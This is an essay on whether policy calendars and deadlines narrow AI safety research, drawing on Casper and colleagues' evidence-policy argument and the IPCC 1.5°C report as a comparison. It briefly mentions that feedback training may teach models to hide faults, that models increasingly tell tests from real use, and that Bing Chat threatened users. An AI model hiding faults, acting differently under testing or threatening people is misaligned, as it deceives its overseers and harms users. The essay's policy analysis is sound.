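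Another reply is that work on legible problems can help solve harder ones. Dai associates this view with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as the example. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. This method makes current models better behaved, and developing it may teach researchers how to align systems too advanced for people to check. Dai would still ask whether working on even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable. One commenter thought the method makes illegible problems worse, which is possible because a model that learns to give answers people like may also learn to hide faults they would dislike. These disagreements are about particular methods, so they don't support a general rule for or against legible work.

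A problem may also be hard to explain because it isn't serious. One sceptic suggested that the longer people have discussed a problem without describing how it would lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. It is reasonable to take such problems somewhat less seriously, but Dai notes that researchers and funders also tend to neglect problems that leaders can't see. A problem may therefore lack such a description only because few people have tried to write one.

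### Explaining an obscure problem in time for a decision

Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is the most valuable work, and almost as good as solving them. This depends on the same disputed claim about what leaders do. If they deploy systems despite problems they can see, showing them one more problem may not stop them. Officials, voters and other researchers could still respond to it, so the work would keep some of its value.

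A policy date can help research on an obscure problem when the problem affects a decision that officials have to make anyway. One example is models' growing ability to distinguish tests from real use. An official drafting a rule on safety tests has to decide what a passed test proves, but may never have thought about this ability. A researcher who explains it at that point helps the official decide, whereas the same explanation a year earlier might have changed nothing.

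Some of Dai's philosophical problems have no such connection to any rule being drafted. Even for the others, a four-week consultation, like the one before the Digital Omnibus on AI, is a bad time to introduce an unfamiliar idea, so researchers have to start explaining it well before the date.

One suggestion from the debate about Dai's argument is to convince leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, so that they don't treat a clean record on familiar problems as proof of safety. A regulator could act on this without understanding any particular obscure problem. For instance, it could require each safety assessment to state which dangers its tests would miss, and it could set a date for revising the list of risks.

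### When officials ask for proof first

Preparing evidence for every decision may also encourage officials to expect a study before they act on any risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that set too high a standard of evidence will systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily find and reduce a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler bias in its associations persists. A record of past success is also weak evidence about unprecedented failures. Nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the space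 shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

Industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action.

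Green's "always" is too strong. Governor Newsom's veto of SB-1047, which Casper and colleagues count among the calls for more evidence, led to a report and a new law in about a year. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases where the people raising the alarm were right. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) gives an example of the opposite error, in which inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

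Casper and colleagues can accept this example because they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and they agree that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them keep records. Here they think a lack of evidence is a reason to act, since the rules will produce some. They propose 15 goals for regulation of this kind:

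| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | 1. Government institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Make developers keep records | 2. Registration of advanced models; 3. intended uses and basic facts; 4. internal risk assessments; 5. independent risk assessments; 6. plans to reduce risks; 7. monitoring after release; 8. security measures; 9. computing power used; 10. shutdown procedures |
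| Put the records to use | 11. Redacted records for the public and full ones for authorities; 12. courts able to compare a developer's records with those of its peers |
| Add other sources of evidence | 13. Labels on AI-generated content; 14. protection for whistleblowers; 15. incident reports |

The record-keeping goals matter because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent in court could find the documents. According to Casper and colleagues, as of February 2025 the EU had adopted 14 of the 15 goals at least in part, while the UK had adopted only the first.

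None of these rules requires officials to know in advance which risk is the worst. A research group worried that policy calendars will narrow its agenda could therefore prepare evidence for dates when officials will decide what companies must record. Monitoring reports and whistleblowers could then reveal problems that no official had thought to ask about. The regulator's categories would still influence what companies report, because a company filling in a form mostly answers the questions on it. Casper and colleagues are also rather quick to treat the burden as light. They note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, but that doesn't reduce the burden on a small developer that hasn't.

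### What a request for one report did to climate research

Climate science offers a test of the worry that policy calendars narrow research, because a political request with a deadline visibly changed what scientists studied. In December 2015, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep global warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for them, to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and ways to stay within that limit.

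Few studies of 1.5C of warming existed, and the IPCC can't commission research. Hulme (2016), in *1.5C and climate research after the Paris Agreement*, doubted that scientists could do the missing work, and the IPCC assess it, in the 30 months available. He asked how far researchers and funders should change their plans to address short-term policy questions, and he disliked seeing a diverse field "corralled" into serving a political agenda. He wanted to protect curiosity-driven research and work that challenges the assumptions behind policy. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Oslo, warned that a report written too soon would favour groups already working on the subject.

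Funders did adjust their plans to fit policy dates. According to Carbon Brief's *UK unveils research priorities for 1.5C climate change goal*, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council asked for projects that would start immediately, last only 12 months, and inform either the IPCC report or the UK's carbon budgets. The Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Understanding the Pathways to and Impacts of 1.5°C Rise in Global Temperature* dates this programme to 2016. UKRI's *Quantifying the cumulative carbon emissions consistent with a 1.5C global warming (TCRE1.5)* describes one project, which aimed to estimate how much carbon dioxide people could still emit and whose main stated beneficiary was the IPCC report.

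A scientist who had helped write earlier IPCC conclusions recalled in The Conversation that many researchers worked tirelessly to get papers accepted by the May 2018 cut-off for the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C. The scientist thought researchers had never before done so many independent studies at such short notice. The report came out that October and cites more than 6,000 studies, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *IPCC publish report on global warming of 1.5°C*.

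The climate scholar Hélène Guillemot, quoted in CICERO's *Introducing 1.5*, found that many scientists considered research on the 1.5°C target problematic, partly because they thought the world would miss it. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) draws on interviews with writers of the IPCC's 1.5°C report and argues that the scientific meaning of 1.5°C came out of political negotiation. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes climate science and climate politics as dependent on each other. *Climate Science for Policy?* (Livingston, 2018) finds tight links between IPCC assessments and countries' research agendas more generally.

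### Whether the shift did harm

The main evidence of harm comes from counts of how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues) compared these counts with the likelihood of each level and found that the reports mention 1.5°C and 2°C far too often and 3°C and above far too rarely. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues) then traced the change over time. In the sixth round of reports, only 14% of the temperatures mentioned were above 2°C, although the world was heading for 2.1–3.9°C by 2100.

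The deadline for the 1.5°C report explains little of this. The shift began in the fifth round, which ended in 2014, before the Paris Agreement but after diplomats had adopted 2°C as a goal. In the sixth round, 1.5°C accounts for 49% of mentions, and leaving out the special report lowers that only to 45%. That small drop probably understates the report's influence, since later assessments could also cite the studies it had prompted. Still, the pattern suggests the politicians' target did more to shape the reports than the rush to meet a date. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) also blame the neglect of extreme warming on the international targets, scientists' fear of sounding alarmist, and the difficulty of studying complex risks.

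Other researchers doubt that there is any neglect. Critics discussing the paper by Jehn and colleagues objected that a report can mention 1.5°C often just by referring to the Paris goal. Burgess and colleagues counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that the most extreme scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, account for about half of the mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that emissions scenarios are a poor measure of research on catastrophe, because catastrophe also depends on how the climate and societies respond.

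Both counts measure what assessment reports mention, and neither shows what scientists would have studied without the Paris target. The request clearly changed research, but whether more important work suffered is much less clear. Interest in extreme scenarios seems to have continued, since by Jehn's own count their share of scenario mentions rose slightly between the fifth and sixth rounds.

The request also had benefits, and in this case a political calendar widened the research agenda. The scientist writing in The Conversation found nothing fundamentally new in the report, but valued its figures on what half a degree would change. For example, limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C could halve the number of people exposed to additional water stress. The scientist also asked why researchers had waited for politicians to raise the question. Small island states, threatened by rising seas,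 had campaigned for a stricter goal, and their success led scientists to study a difference they had largely ignored.

Governments used the report's results, but outside the UN climate talks, where they had requested them. *Post-Paris policy relevance* (Hermansen, Lahn and colleagues, 2021) describes failed attempts to have the talks formally acknowledge the report. The EU used it to develop and justify its net-zero emissions target, and Norwegians used it both to defend and to attack their government's climate policy.

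### Testing the claim on AI safety

The climate case suggests that AI researchers should worry more about lasting legal categories than about any single deadline. A threshold such as the AI Act's 10²⁵ computing operations can shape research for years after it takes effect.

The European standards bodies' pause on proposals that the Commission had not requested is a small example of how a deadline and a regulator's list can crowd out other work. However, the pause affected standards writing rather than research, and it was meant to be temporary.

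A better test would be to sort AI safety papers and grants by topic and compare the years before and after a law fixed its categories. If topics named in the law grew much faster than equally serious topics it left out, that would support the worry. Counting grants and researchers' time would avoid the main weakness of the climate studies, which counted only words. Researchers would have to agree beforehand on which topics are equally serious, which would be hard.

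Researchers who ignore policy dates also face outside pressure. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values connected with performance were far more common than user rights or ethical principles. They also note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Regulators' questions may distort AI research, but they can also offset the influence of the companies that fund much of it.

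### The case for working to dates

Deadlines help get studies finished. Without the cut-off in May 2018, some of the papers on 1.5°C would probably have appeared years later or not at all. An AI safety project with no deadline can go on until the models it tested are obsolete. A deadline can also make people publish too early, so it helps most when the method already works and the team only has to stop refining it.

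Work on present policy can also continue alongside work that no official has asked for. Jess Whittlestone describes three paths in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Advocates can try to raise political interest in AI safety by making better arguments to officials or the public. They can accept the current level of interest and look for policies that also serve other goals. Or they can draft proposals that have no chance today and keep them until interest rises, perhaps after an accident.

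Whittlestone would pursue all three at once. A single organisation would be unlikely to manage this, so different groups would have to coordinate. This resembles Leicht's plan for narrow bets, except that Whittlestone's groups would agree on who does what instead of hoping that their choices differ. A think tank could then spend nearly all its time on the AI Act without narrowing the field, as long as another group was working on problems outside the Act.

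Looking for policies that also serve other goals carries the greatest risk of distorting the research agenda. Whittlestone's examples are technologies that defend against AI risks, governments' ability to monitor AI, and preparation for crises, and Whittlestone insists that the other benefits be genuine. But even with honest motives, a group that keeps describing loss of control as a cybersecurity problem may end up studying only the part that resembles cybersecurity.

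### Keeping room for undated work

A simple check is to ask whether we would still do each proposed study if the date disappeared. In the earlier comparison, the general method would pass because it is useful enough to other researchers to justify the work, but the study of one rule would fail. The British project on carbon emissions would probably pass too, since climate scientists need to know how emissions affect temperature whatever governments decide.

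A team shouldn't reject every study that would lose its point if a vote were cancelled. An estimate of how long companies need to add marks to AI-generated content could be very useful the month before legislators set the deadline, even though it is useless afterwards. Asking whether work depends on a vote is more useful for noticing when almost everything a team does depends on the same one.

Reserving a share of the budget for undated work is a stronger protection. A third seems a reasonable starting point for a group that mainly serves policymakers, though this is only a judgement. Assigning some staff full-time or setting aside whole months is safer than promising everyone a free day each week, because free days will be the first thing given up when urgent requests arrive. The days that a rapid-response team keeps open for urgent questions shouldn't count towards the share. Undated projects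 also need deadlines of their own, or staff will always put them off to work on projects that have one.

Somebody other than the policy staff should choose these projects. In Britain, the Haldane principle holds that researchers, not politicians, should decide how to spend research money. But a British research council still issued the 12-month call for studies of 1.5°C, so such a principle may offer little protection without a reserved budget.

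Teams can also add a question of their own to a study that officials want. A team evaluating a model for the AI Office might test for the listed risks, then use the last two days to look for behaviour that fits none of them. This adds little work, and the team might not get access to the model again.

Finally, the inventory needs a section for findings that don't answer any official's question. For each new project, the team should also record whether an official, a company, a funder or the team itself first raised the question. After two or three years, the team could use these records to see whether its own questions were disappearing. If several groups published their records, researchers would also have some of the data needed to test whether policy calendars are narrowing AI safety research.
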